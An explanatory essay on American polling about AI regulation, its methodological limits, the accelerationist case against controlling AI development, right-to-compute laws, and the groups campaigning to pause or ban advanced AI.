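The institute says that Democrats and Republicans land "two to six points apart" on its main safety items and calls the differences negligible, but its survey is too small to show that they are. It had roughly 350 Democrats and 340 Republicans, which weighting reduces to the equivalent of about 190 and 185. For shares around 85%, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about 7 points. A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems had the support of 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans,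 so the true gap could be anything from zero to about 12 points.

When the choice was between the temporary ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. That 17-point gap is wider than the 11-point gap on export controls, which the institute states is the widest party gap in its study. Majorities of both parties want safeguards, but Republicans are less willing to halt development when the alternative is no regulation.

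Small groups are a problem in better samples as well. Annenberg first reported that 72% of independents surveyed in the spring thought the government had done too little, but its August tables put the figure from the same survey at 61%. The change may be because the later tables also count people who didn't state a party. The survey had only about 160 independents, so the margin of error is around 10 points.

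A margin of error covers only random sampling error. The institute recruited from online panels that anyone can join, the kind of sample that Roser left out of the comparison of feelings about AI, and no formula corrects for how people who sign up differ from those who don't. In 2023 the institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions and got similar results, which is mildly reassuring, although YouGov's respondents are also volunteers.

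Results can also depend on who is surveyed. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) used commercial voter files to check who had voted, and found that voters favoured regulation more than non-voters did. Surveys of likely voters, such as the institute's, may therefore overstate support among all adults.

### Why support may look stronger than it is

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, which survey researchers call agreement bias or acquiescence. The AI Policy Institute's highest figures all come from questions open to this bias, because they asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed off switch, 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 84% that "there is a serious risk of losing control" which Congress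 should address. The last statement also combines two claims, so someone who doubts the risk but thinks Congress should look into it has no good answer.

An off switch is also easy to support. It sounds like something every machine should have, and the question did not mention how one would work, who would hold it or how it might affect the product's price or quality. The institute's question on shared international safety standards, by contrast, included a warning that China might "continue developing AI without restrictions", and 55% supported the standards while 26% opposed them. The proposals are different, so the 31-point gap in support doesn't cleanly measure the warning's effect, but the 86% support for an off switch is a poor guide to how people respond to an opposing argument.

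AI safety campaigners aren't the only sponsors who write survey questions that suit them. In spring 2025 the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, paid for a survey by Rasmussen. Rasmussen first told respondents that the spread of AI "raises serious concerns about how AI might treat people", then asked if they would support a law about how developers design it (Rasmussen Reports, *Questions*, 2025). Rasmussen Reports announced that 77% would. Its plainer question about regulation got 61% support.

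Weakly held opinions are harder to detect, because a person who has never thought about AI policy can still pick an answer. One sign is how many people choose "not sure" when a survey offers it. A third of Annenberg's respondents did so when asked whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation.

Another sign of firmness is whether people give the same answer twice. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both waves, four months apart, and calculated how closely their two answers matched, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The figure was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country, 0.55 for local data centres, and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. Expectations about AI's impact were thus about as steady as people's reports of their own behaviour. Annenberg did not publish this figure for the regulation question, though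 the share saying "too little" hardly moved.

There is also some evidence that support holds up when people hear opposing arguments. In a survey described in the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still backed all five proposals before Congress that the survey covered, as well as a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

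### What if safety means losing to China?

Opponents of strict rules most often argue that regulation would let China take the lead in AI, so pollsters have included that outcome in their questions. The size of the majority supporting strict rules then depends on how certain the question makes that outcome sound.

Few people oppose AI rules just because they would slow progress. In Gallup's survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs came later.

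Mentioning China does not always change people's answers much. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to manage the risks and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But hardly anyone opposes being careful, and the question did not say that the careful approach would let China win. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a harder test, in which Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 to choose between stricter rules and keeping the American lead. A majority still chose stricter rules. Among Republicans, supporters of stricter rules outnumbered opponents but were not a majority.

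The closest result comes from the pollster Scott Rasmussen, in Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026). In March 2026, 43% of registered voters said letting companies develop AI with limited regulation was the bigger risk. A third said the bigger risk was strict regulation that might let a country like China become the world leader, and 23% weren't sure. The printed question offered only "limited" and "strict" regulation, so people who wanted something in between had to pick one or say they weren't sure. Respondents were also asked which risk was bigger, not which policy they preferred. Even so, the 10-point lead is much smaller than Gallup's 71.

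Gallup found that 79% of Americans think it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, but control seems to matter more to them. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll from September 2026 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

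None of these questions involved a personal sacrifice. A voter who is willing to let the country fall behind in AI may not be willing to pay more for a service or wait longer for a drug, and polls about China don't measure how many would be.

### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, which makes it harder for people to say yes to everything. In this method, researchers show people pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random, ask which one they prefer, and work out from thousands of choices how much each feature matters. These proposals put either innovation or safety first, left regulation to either government or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally.

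The polling company Dynata ran the experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 in each country, using quotas for age, gender and education. People judged proposals for AI at work, in policing and in war after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks in each area.

Safety mattered most to people across the seven countries. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first (about 56% versus 44%). In many pairs both proposals had the same aim, so when the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety-first proposal somewhat more often, perhaps 60% of the time. Their preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong.

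| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No significant preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |
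| UK | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| US | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in six countries put safety ahead of innovation. They report the same for a seventh, China, but the difference there was small enough to be chance (p = 0.072). People had no clear preference between government and company rules for AI in the workplace, but they preferred government rules for AI in policing and war.

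These results are a reason for caution about the 80–9 majorities in ordinary polls. When safety was one feature among several, people often chose a proposal that put innovation first. Even the less popular features got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so these choices weren't a rejection of regulation. A 12-point difference in a conjoint experiment also doesn't show how many people hold a preference, because it could come from a mild preference that nearly everyone has or a strong one that a minority has.

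In a question separate from the experiment, the average respondent in every country agreed that "AI requires regulation". Support was lowest in India and South Africa. Agreement bias may have raised the scores, because the question asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. Seeing AI as risky predicted people's answers, but left–right ideology and trust in government did not.

### Wanting rules from a government they don't trust

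Many Americans who want the government to regulate AI doubt that it can. In a 2026 poll, Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has barely changed since 2023. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that two-thirds of Americans share that doubt. Labow reports that when AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said neither, 23% said the Democrats and 21% said the Republicans.

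This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the realistic alternative to government is often the companies, which people trust less. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred standards set by the government to standards set by companies by 62% to 24%. Yet in the Fox News poll in May, 54% of voters said the technology industry should have "a great deal of responsibility" for dealing with AI regulation, slightly more than the 51% who said the same of the federal government. Respondents could name both, and people can hold a company responsible for something without trusting it to act unsupervised.

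When surveys offer a longer list, people most often choose independent experts. Navigator asked Americans to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, and 48% chose independent experts from outside both government and the industry, while 33% chose a new federal agency. AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% trusted none of those listed. In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to do it.

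Gallup asked separately who should write the rules. 54% named the government, 53% named companies working together, and only 16% would let each company write its own. A law that made companies submit to testing by outside experts would fit these answers fairly well if the government enforced it, since the experts can't fine anyone.

People are less sure about working with other countries. Fox News found voters split, with 51% for coordinating AI regulation with other countries and 49% for acting alone. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans opposed it. The AI Policy Institute found 55% support for shared standards, but its question compared them to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, which may have raised support.

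### Should Washington override the states?

Congress has been most divided over preemption, but many voters don't have a settled view of it. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% weren't sure.

The AI Policy Institute gave voters three options. Half said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation, 20% said states should be allowed to set their own rules, and 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI at all. Even among Republicans, only 20% wanted to bar state regulation. The institute adds the first two groups and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority.

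The 50% in the middle could equally be counted with the other side. They want states to act until Congress does, and many of them might accept a federal law that replaced state rules. Together with the 16%, they make 66% who may be open to preemption once there is a federal law to replace the state ones. The survey gives little support to a ban on state rules with no federal replacement, such as the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, or to an executive order that targets state laws without a federal law to replace them.

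It is much less informative about the Great American AI Act draft, which would override state rules on how companies develop AI but also set federal ones. Supporters could cite the 66% and opponents the 70%, but the institute didn't ask whether voters would want states to be able to set stricter rules than the federal law.

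## Who opposes any control of AI development, and why?

Perhaps 5–10% of American adults oppose all rules on AI, but some rich and well-connected people defend their outlook. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down will lead to deaths. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to him, and that he was about to speak at Schumer's forum on AI.

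Most people who fight AI bills still want some rules for AI, and they hold at least four positions that are hard to reconcile.

### Four positions

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, is the clearest defender of having no control at all. On the podcast Manifold in July 2026, he said he thinks "no regulation is best" for now, until people work out how the technology functions. Andreessen comes close to this position but doesn't propose any policy. He names "risk management" and "trust and safety" as parts of a campaign against technology. If any slowing of AI leads to deaths, as he claims, few rules on building it could be acceptable.

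A larger group would accept rules on what people do with AI but not on the models. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, made this case to New Hampshire legislators in its *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026). Its examples of good reasons to restrict computing are preventing fraud and protecting minors from deepfakes, and in both cases a user commits the harm. Under such rules, someone who cloned a voice to defraud a pensioner would break the law, but the company that trained the voice model would not have needed permission to train it.

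Others want one light federal rule and no state rules. Representative Erin Houchin made this case for the draft Great American AI Act's approach to building models. Supporters accept some control over building AI but disagree with the states about who should exercise it. If Congress blocked state laws first and never agreed on a federal standard, developers would end up with almost no rules.

Finally, some people think control is impossible. Someone can make this prediction while wishing it were false. Verdon told Manifold that nobody has the power to stop progress, yet he also warns that regulators could cause lost decades. He seems to mean that the long-run direction is fixed but governments can still cause a lot of suffering on the way. That view is consistent, but it means accepting that control can have an effect.

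### From Nick Land to Andreessen

Accelerationism is older than the current dispute. In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism as a kind of intelligence that improves itself through competition, and did not expect humans to stay in charge of it.

Verdon took up this idea in May 2022, when he announced "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) on Twitter. Several users asked in reply what e/acc was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have funded much of the research on AI risk. Verdon told Manifold that fear of AI was the only ideology available when he arrived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that he wanted to provide a counterweight.

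The founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), followed on 10 July 2022. It sets out a theory of civilisation in bullet points, drawing on physics, evolution and free-market economics. Verdon remembers writing his share during his last two weeks of holiday before he started Extropic, a company that designs unconventional chips for AI.

Andreessen published his manifesto in October 2023. He borrowed the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, and he put Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord on a list of "patron saints" alongside Adam Smith and Friedrich Hayek. He also paraphrased the Futurist Manifesto of 1909, whose author, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, is on the list too. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* noted that Andreessen had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle by then.

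The two texts differ on what will happen to people. Verdon and bayeslord have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect intelligence to move into machines in order to spread to the stars, while Andreessen thinks humans will always be "the masters of technology". Some investors who added e/acc to their profiles had presumably read only Andreessen's more reassuring text.

Forbes revealed in late 2023 that Beff Jezos was Verdon, who had worked on quantum computing at Google (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). The movement described itself as leaderless, but he was its most recognisable figure.

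### "Decels", "doomers" and murder

Accelerationists call people who want to slow AI down "decels", short for decelerationists, and people who expect a catastrophe "doomers". According to 404 Media, the movement's leaders present the dispute as a battle between good accelerationists and evil decels. The label "decel" covers both voters who want safety tests before release and people who want all frontier training stopped, even though most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred standards to a ban.

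Andreessen writes that his enemies are "bad ideas", not bad people. A few paragraphs later, he says the people who hold those ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's term for a bitterness that distorts a person's values. Verdon joked to Manifold that he asks people worried about AI whether they have an anxiety disorder. Such remarks might explain why someone fears AI, but they aren't evidence about whether it is dangerous.

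Verdon also argues that people who dwell on AI disaster help to bring it about, which he calls "hyperstition". The argument has some merit, because a lab that trains a model on hacking to study the danger will get a model that is better at hacking. That is a reason to be careful with some kinds of safety research, but it doesn't show that a disaster is less likely if nobody has thought about it.

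The critics can be just as rude. A commenter in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, called Verdon's philosophy "weak and cowardly". Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes belief in an all-powerful AI as a cult whose conclusions the mainstream now treats as settled fact. Her criticism applies to accelerationists and many of their opponents. Axios similarly noted in 2023 that both sides thought AI would decide civilisation's fate, and that a separate camp, many of them academics, dismissed the quarrel as hype.

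Andreessen claims that preventing AI that would have saved lives is "a form of murder". Murder normally requires an intent to kill, and a legislator who votes for safety tests is trying to prevent deaths. If murder instead includes every foreseeable and preventable death, then a company that skips a test and causes a fatal accident is also guilty of it. Supporters and opponents of regulation could then both make the accusation, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

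It is unclear how seriously to take the tone, because Verdon says he chose it for effect. He told Manifold that his own opinions might fall between safety and unlimited acceleration, but that he took the opposite extreme to the prevailing view to create a rival one. Short, provocative posts reached far more people than careful ones, and he believed that policy would follow public opinion.

### Does physics tell civilisation to grow?

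*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* contains the movement's most unusual argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more energy and dissipate it.
2. Life, intelligence and markets are increasingly effective ways of doing this.
3. People should follow this tendency, the "will of the universe".
4. So people should speed up the growth of intelligence and energy use.

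The accelerationist argument is weakest where it moves from what the universe does to what people should do, a step philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy. The forum commenter complains that accelerationists respond to this objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. That answer replaces a claim about what is good with a claim about what is possible. A reader of the *Notes* illustrated the objection with a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the patient's death would return useful nutrients to the ecosystem.

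The physics is also shakier than it looks. Verdon and bayeslord rely partly on a theorem by the physicist Gavin Crooks, which compares the chance that a process runs forwards with the chance that it runs in reverse:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(dissipated work / *kT*)

Here *k* is a constant and *T* is the temperature. The theorem implies that a process that wastes a lot of energy is very unlikely to reverse. It doesn't imply that matter will end up in whatever process wastes the most, or that civilisations that burn more energy are more likely to exist.

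Verdon's newer slogan, "accelerate or die", avoids the fallacy by appealing to self-interest. He argues that groups that adapt faster outcompete the others, so anyone who wants their family, company or ideas to last should embrace technology. But what lasts may not be what they wanted to preserve. Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosts Manifold, asked Verdon about people who don't care whether something better replaces humans. Verdon replied that they have to step outside the game and look at the whole. Someone who accelerates for the sake of their grandchildren, though, has no reason to welcome a future without grandchildren. A group can also adapt quickly and still destroy itself.

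Andreessen bases his case on growth rather than thermodynamics. He argues that everything good depends on growth, which can come only from population, natural resources or technology. Because the first two have limits, he concludes that technology is the only lasting source. He wants to raise everyone's energy use to American levels and then increase it a thousandfold.

Andreessen's best evidence is nuclear power. President Nixon wanted 1,000 American plants by 2000, and Andreessen blames the precautionary principle for the country's failure to build them. He is right that rules can do great harm by preventing things, and that this harm is hard to see. That is a good reason to consider the harm each rule might do, but some rules will still be worth having. Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, with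 the rest going to society. If so much of the benefit goes to other people, some of the harm might too, and innovators won't automatically compensate them.

### What can a regulator know?

Andreessen takes his case against central control from Hayek, who argued that knowledge about what people need and what works is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and that planners make worse decisions than markets because no office can collect it all. By this reasoning, an AI regulator will also decide badly, because it is a kind of planner.

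Verdon and bayeslord add an argument from biology. According to a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to how much its members vary in fitness. They infer that rules which make companies more alike will slow improvement. They also think regulators' models are far too simple for a system as chaotic as society, which makes accurate control "practically impossible".

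This is a strong argument against a ministry choosing the best chip or training method. It is weaker against safety rules, because prices reflect what buyers and sellers want, not the harm to others. If a customer uses a model to design a pathogen, both the customer and the seller may be happy with the sale. Hayek himself accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that banning poisonous substances was compatible with a competitive economy. Natural selection also works by letting failures die, so it can't protect against a single failure that kills everybody.

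Hsu suggested keeping as much variety as possible while reducing the chance of the worst outcomes for humans. Verdon said nobody can do this, because breakthroughs are extreme outcomes too. His objection would hold against a rule that suppressed everything unusual, but a test of whether a model helps people make bioweapons targets only one kind of extreme outcome. It's hard to see why such a test would stop the same model from helping with nuclear fusion.

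A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, thinks the main disagreement is whether markets will make AI safe without outside help. Verdon expects them to, since he thinks a company that built only what customers want would not build an AI that dominates everyone. Customers punish failures they notice, but they can't punish behaviour that stays hidden from them, and there is no second try after a catastrophe.

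### How many lives does a delay cost?

The claim that slowing AI down is murder rests on a serious argument. Opponents of control say that advanced AI will prevent many deaths, for example by finding cures and making cars safer, so if it is delayed, some people will die who would otherwise have lived.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument counts only the lives lost to delay. A delay may also save lives by making a catastrophe less likely. Andreessen gives no figures, so those below are illustrative.

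Suppose that AI would save 10 million lives a year, that a one-year delay postpones all of this, and that extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive. The delay breaks even if it reduces the probability of extinction by

10 million / 8 billion = 0.00125, or 0.125 percentage points

A delay that cut the risk from 5% to 4.5% would save 40 million lives on average and lose 10 million. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different thresholds.

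| Changed assumption | Break-even cut in extinction risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.125 |
| AI would save 1 million lives a year | 0.0125 |
| AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year | 0.75 |
| The delay lasts ten years | 1.25 |
| Existing models stay in use and already provide 90% of the benefit | 0.0125 |
| Each person saved gains 10 years of life, and extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.031 |
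| 80 billion people count, most of them not yet born | 0.0125 |

Larger medical benefits can't much increase the reduction in risk needed to justify a one-year delay, because only about 60 million people die each year. Counting future people can lower the required reduction almost without limit. Someone who cares about the next thousand generations will therefore accept a delay for a tiny reduction in risk, while someone who cares only about people alive today would require a larger one.

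The level of risk matters even more. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% should reject the delay under the original assumptions, even if it removed the danger completely, because it would save only 8 million lives on average. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, a year's delay has to remove an eighth of that risk to be worthwhile. At 10%, it has to remove only one eightieth. An accelerationist and a safety campaigner could therefore agree about the cures, the population and the arithmetic but disagree about the delay because they estimate the risk differently.

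A delay also might not reduce the risk. If there is only an even chance that researchers use the extra year well, then using it well has to reduce the risk by twice as much, or 0.25 percentage points, to justify the delay. If cautious companies stop while reckless ones continue, the risk could rise, and the delay would then increase expected deaths both through the wait itself and through the higher risk of disaster. The case for delay also depends on the disaster being enormous. For a disaster that would kill 100 million people, a one-year delay would be justified only if it lowered the probability by at least 10 percentage points.

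But most bills before Congress would not delay AI by a year. On these figures, a three-month test that delayed all the benefits would lead to 2.5 million deaths and break even if it reduced the risk by 0.031 percentage points. A duty to publish a safety plan would delay almost nothing. Andreessen's phrase "any deceleration" covers all of these.

### Would control lead to tyranny?

In the Manifold interview, Hsu and Verdon worked through a chain of reasoning that many libertarians find persuasive:

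1. A country that lets AI develop freely will outcompete countries that restrict it, so restrictions work only if they apply everywhere.
2. Applying them everywhere takes a world authority with power over every lab and every stock of chips.
3. Such an authority would attract people who want power, and it would keep the most capable AI for itself.
4. So controlling AI ends in tyranny.

Verdon adds that the authority's AI might understand people well enough to manufacture their consent, making democracy an illusion. His remedy is to spread AI as widely as possible. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) discusses his idea of a "Second Amendment for AI", named after the US constitutional right to bear arms. In 2026 he was still calling for such an amendment to protect ownership of computing hardware, and for free-speech protection for what AI systems write.

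The worry about who would run a world authority is reasonable, and supporters of a permanent global ban need to answer it. Milder rules don't require such an authority. According to EPIC, a privacy group, California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to a state office. The state can enforce this without searching people's homes. Accelerationists may reply that small powers grow, and the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026, without any new statute, supports their argument better than a hypothetical world government does.

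Power can also concentrate when governments do nothing. Verdon thinks the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI capability between one company or country and everyone else. An unregulated race could produce that gap, so someone who shares his fear could reasonably want stronger competition law or outside inspection of the leading lab.

### The race with China

Some opponents also argue that advanced AI will determine which countries are powerful, that China won't slow down even if it signs a treaty, and that a world led by an autocracy would be less free. They conclude that American rules that hold back the country's labs make everyone worse off. Andreessen writes that democracies with weak technology "lose to their autocratic rivals". Verdon thinks that if the United States and China agreed to pause, both would secretly carry on because they have too much to gain.

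The argument has had some effect on legislators. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that fear of foreign competition, especially after the excitement over China's DeepSeek, helped slow the push for state laws on AI safety and consumer protection. President Trump's change of federal policy and sceptical governors also contributed.

The argument about racing China is stronger against rules that slow development more. It is a good objection to an American pause that China ignores, but a weak one to a duty to publish a safety plan, which would hardly affect the race. The lab employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had a similar worry about slowing down alone. If the two countries agreed to a pause, cheating would be difficult because training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which would be hard to hide, though cheaper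 training methods could change that.

The argument also conflicts with Verdon's fear of tyranny. People who worry about China usually want America to be ahead, but Verdon told Manifold that the safest outcome is a rough balance in which nobody can dominate anyone else. An American lead large enough to settle the contest would be the kind of gap he warns about.

### Do rules protect the biggest companies?

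Rules may keep competitors out, because some of the cost of obeying a law is the same for a company of any size. Compliance that costs $2 million a year takes 0.4% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, and 40% from one that earns $5 million. Large companies also have lobbyists who can help write the law. The companies already at the top may even ask for rules, and OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models in 2023. Andreessen names regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels among his enemies.

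People who aren't accelerationists make this argument too. Mullin (2026), a writer for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* to a bill that would make developers identify and disclose the copyrighted works in their training data. Mullin says compliance is practically impossible and the bill would entrench the largest AI companies.

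Lawmakers usually respond to the objection that regulation shuts out start-ups by exempting small companies. New York narrowed its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, matching California's threshold, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). The draft Great American AI Act used the same figure for its main duties. A start-up with $5 million in revenue has no compliance costs under rules like these, so the rules can't keep it out of the market.

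Thresholds that exempt small companies don't solve everything, because a company just below the line has a reason to stay there and legislators can lower the line later. Revenue is also a crude measure of danger, since a lab with billions from investors but nothing to sell yet could train a powerful model and be exempt. Under a licensing system, officials may decide case by case, which would favour companies that know the officials well, even if small companies were exempt.

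Capture can also weaken rules. The amendments that raised New York's threshold cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, and delayed enforcement until January 2027. The large developers that the law still covers gained from these changes, whoever asked for them.

### Who still wants no rules in 2026?

Even Verdon, who used to favour pure decentralisation, told Manifold that he now thinks some balance is important. He reasons that because very little information reaches the top of a society, very little control should flow back down. His model is the US Federal Reserve, which makes one simple choice (presumably he means the interest rate) and leaves the rest to companies. He thinks "maybe we can have some regulation for AI", but he still opposes every current bill because he thinks no one is proposing anything with the right scope.

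He also thinks his side won, "at least for now", by preventing what he sees as excessive regulation, but he suspects the trend may be reversing.

Andreessen's manifesto is still on the website of his firm, a16z, but the tech right to which he belongs now campaigns for a single federal law rather than no law. In April 2026, an a16z podcast hosted a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, about whether anyone can or should steer AI progress (*Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, 2026). Buterin advocates d/acc, his own milder version of accelerationism, which favours speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves. The firm has also released an episode making the case against an AI pause.

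Others oppose all control in principle but compromise in practice. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* is by "a radical libertarian at heart" who is more moderate for pragmatic reasons. Few prominent people now seem to argue that AI should never have any rules. The movement's more lasting influence is probably on the vocabulary of people who want something less extreme.

### What do right-to-compute laws do?

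Libertarians and industry groups have also tried to turn part of this outlook into state law. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to enact a "right to compute". Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* reports that the bill's sponsor, Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, said there had been "a lot of very bad AI legislation" and was pleased that Montana had gone the opposite way from most states. The bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank on whose board he serves.

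Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This wording puts the burden of proof on the government and is close to strict scrutiny, the test that courts apply to many limits on free speech. Strict scrutiny is much harder to meet than the test American courts normally apply to economic regulations, which they uphold if the legislature had a rational basis for them.

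The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts bills for state legislators, promotes a nearly identical text, the *Right to Compute Act*. It defines computing resources broadly enough to include software, algorithms and machine learning, and sets no limit on the owner's size, so it appears to protect a technology company's data centre as well as a student's laptop. It covers government actions including any "condition, test, permit" that restricts how owners normally use their computers. A state that adopted it and made testing of models compulsory would probably have to justify the requirement in court. A duty to publish a safety plan seems less likely to count as a restriction, although judges would have to decide.

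These laws still allow some control of AI. ALEC's text allows restrictions for several reasons, including fraud, harmful deepfakes and the risks of AI systems that run critical infrastructure, and it doesn't change federal law. Montana's act contains an AI safety rule. Its full title, as given in Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), includes "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

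Other states have been slower to follow. In New Hampshire a right-to-compute bill passed the House unanimously, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), but it ended in "interim study" and did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). In January 2026 the House had already rejected a constitutional amendment (LegiList, *CACR 6*, 2026), which would have been stronger because a later legislature can repeal or override an ordinary statute but not a constitutional right. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* also lists bills in Ohio and South Dakota and a failed one in Idaho.

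Critics predicted in Gizmodo that large corporations would benefit most, because the laws make it harder for states and towns to regulate AI projects. Data centres may be the first real test of these laws. ALEC's text covers local ordinances and permits, but it counts preventing nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest. A town under such a law could probably still limit a data centre's noise, but a complete ban would be harder to defend. By August 2026 more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centres, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), and legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills.

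## Who wants development slowed or stopped, and where do they disagree?

The campaign to slow AI down reached a wide audience with the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. No lab stopped training, but many of the experts who signed hadn't expected a pause and hoped mainly to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public.

Two months later another American nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement. Its *Statement on AI Risk* said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It made no demands, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it without having to change what they were doing.

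On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute returned to making demands with a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates. They would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and only if the public was firmly in favour. Steve Bannon was among the signers from the political right. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) described the target as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a person. The two terms aren't interchangeable here, because a ban on AGI would take effect much earlier.

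### Who asks for what?

PauseAI is the best-known protest group. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, and its largest funder is now the Future of Life Institute, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Holly Elmore runs a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. Two activists who had been involved in PauseAI wanted to break the law to obstruct AI labs. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman, and in 2024 they started Stop AI.

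The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has argued for longer than anyone that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. ControlAI lobbies legislators. Its US director, Connor Leahy, warned of extinction in a Democracy Now! interview that followed a protester's call from jail.

| Group | Main demand | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A moratorium on advanced AI until there are verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls | Legal protest, lobbying |
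| Stop AI | An immediate ban on AI development | Blockades, other civil disobedience |
| Future of Life Institute | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Open letters, grants |
| MIRI | An international halt | Research, books, advice to governments |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | Briefings for legislators |
| Center for AI Safety | Priority for the risk of extinction, and safety rules for labs | Public statements, research |
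| AI ethics researchers | Limits on the harm AI already does | Research, journalism |
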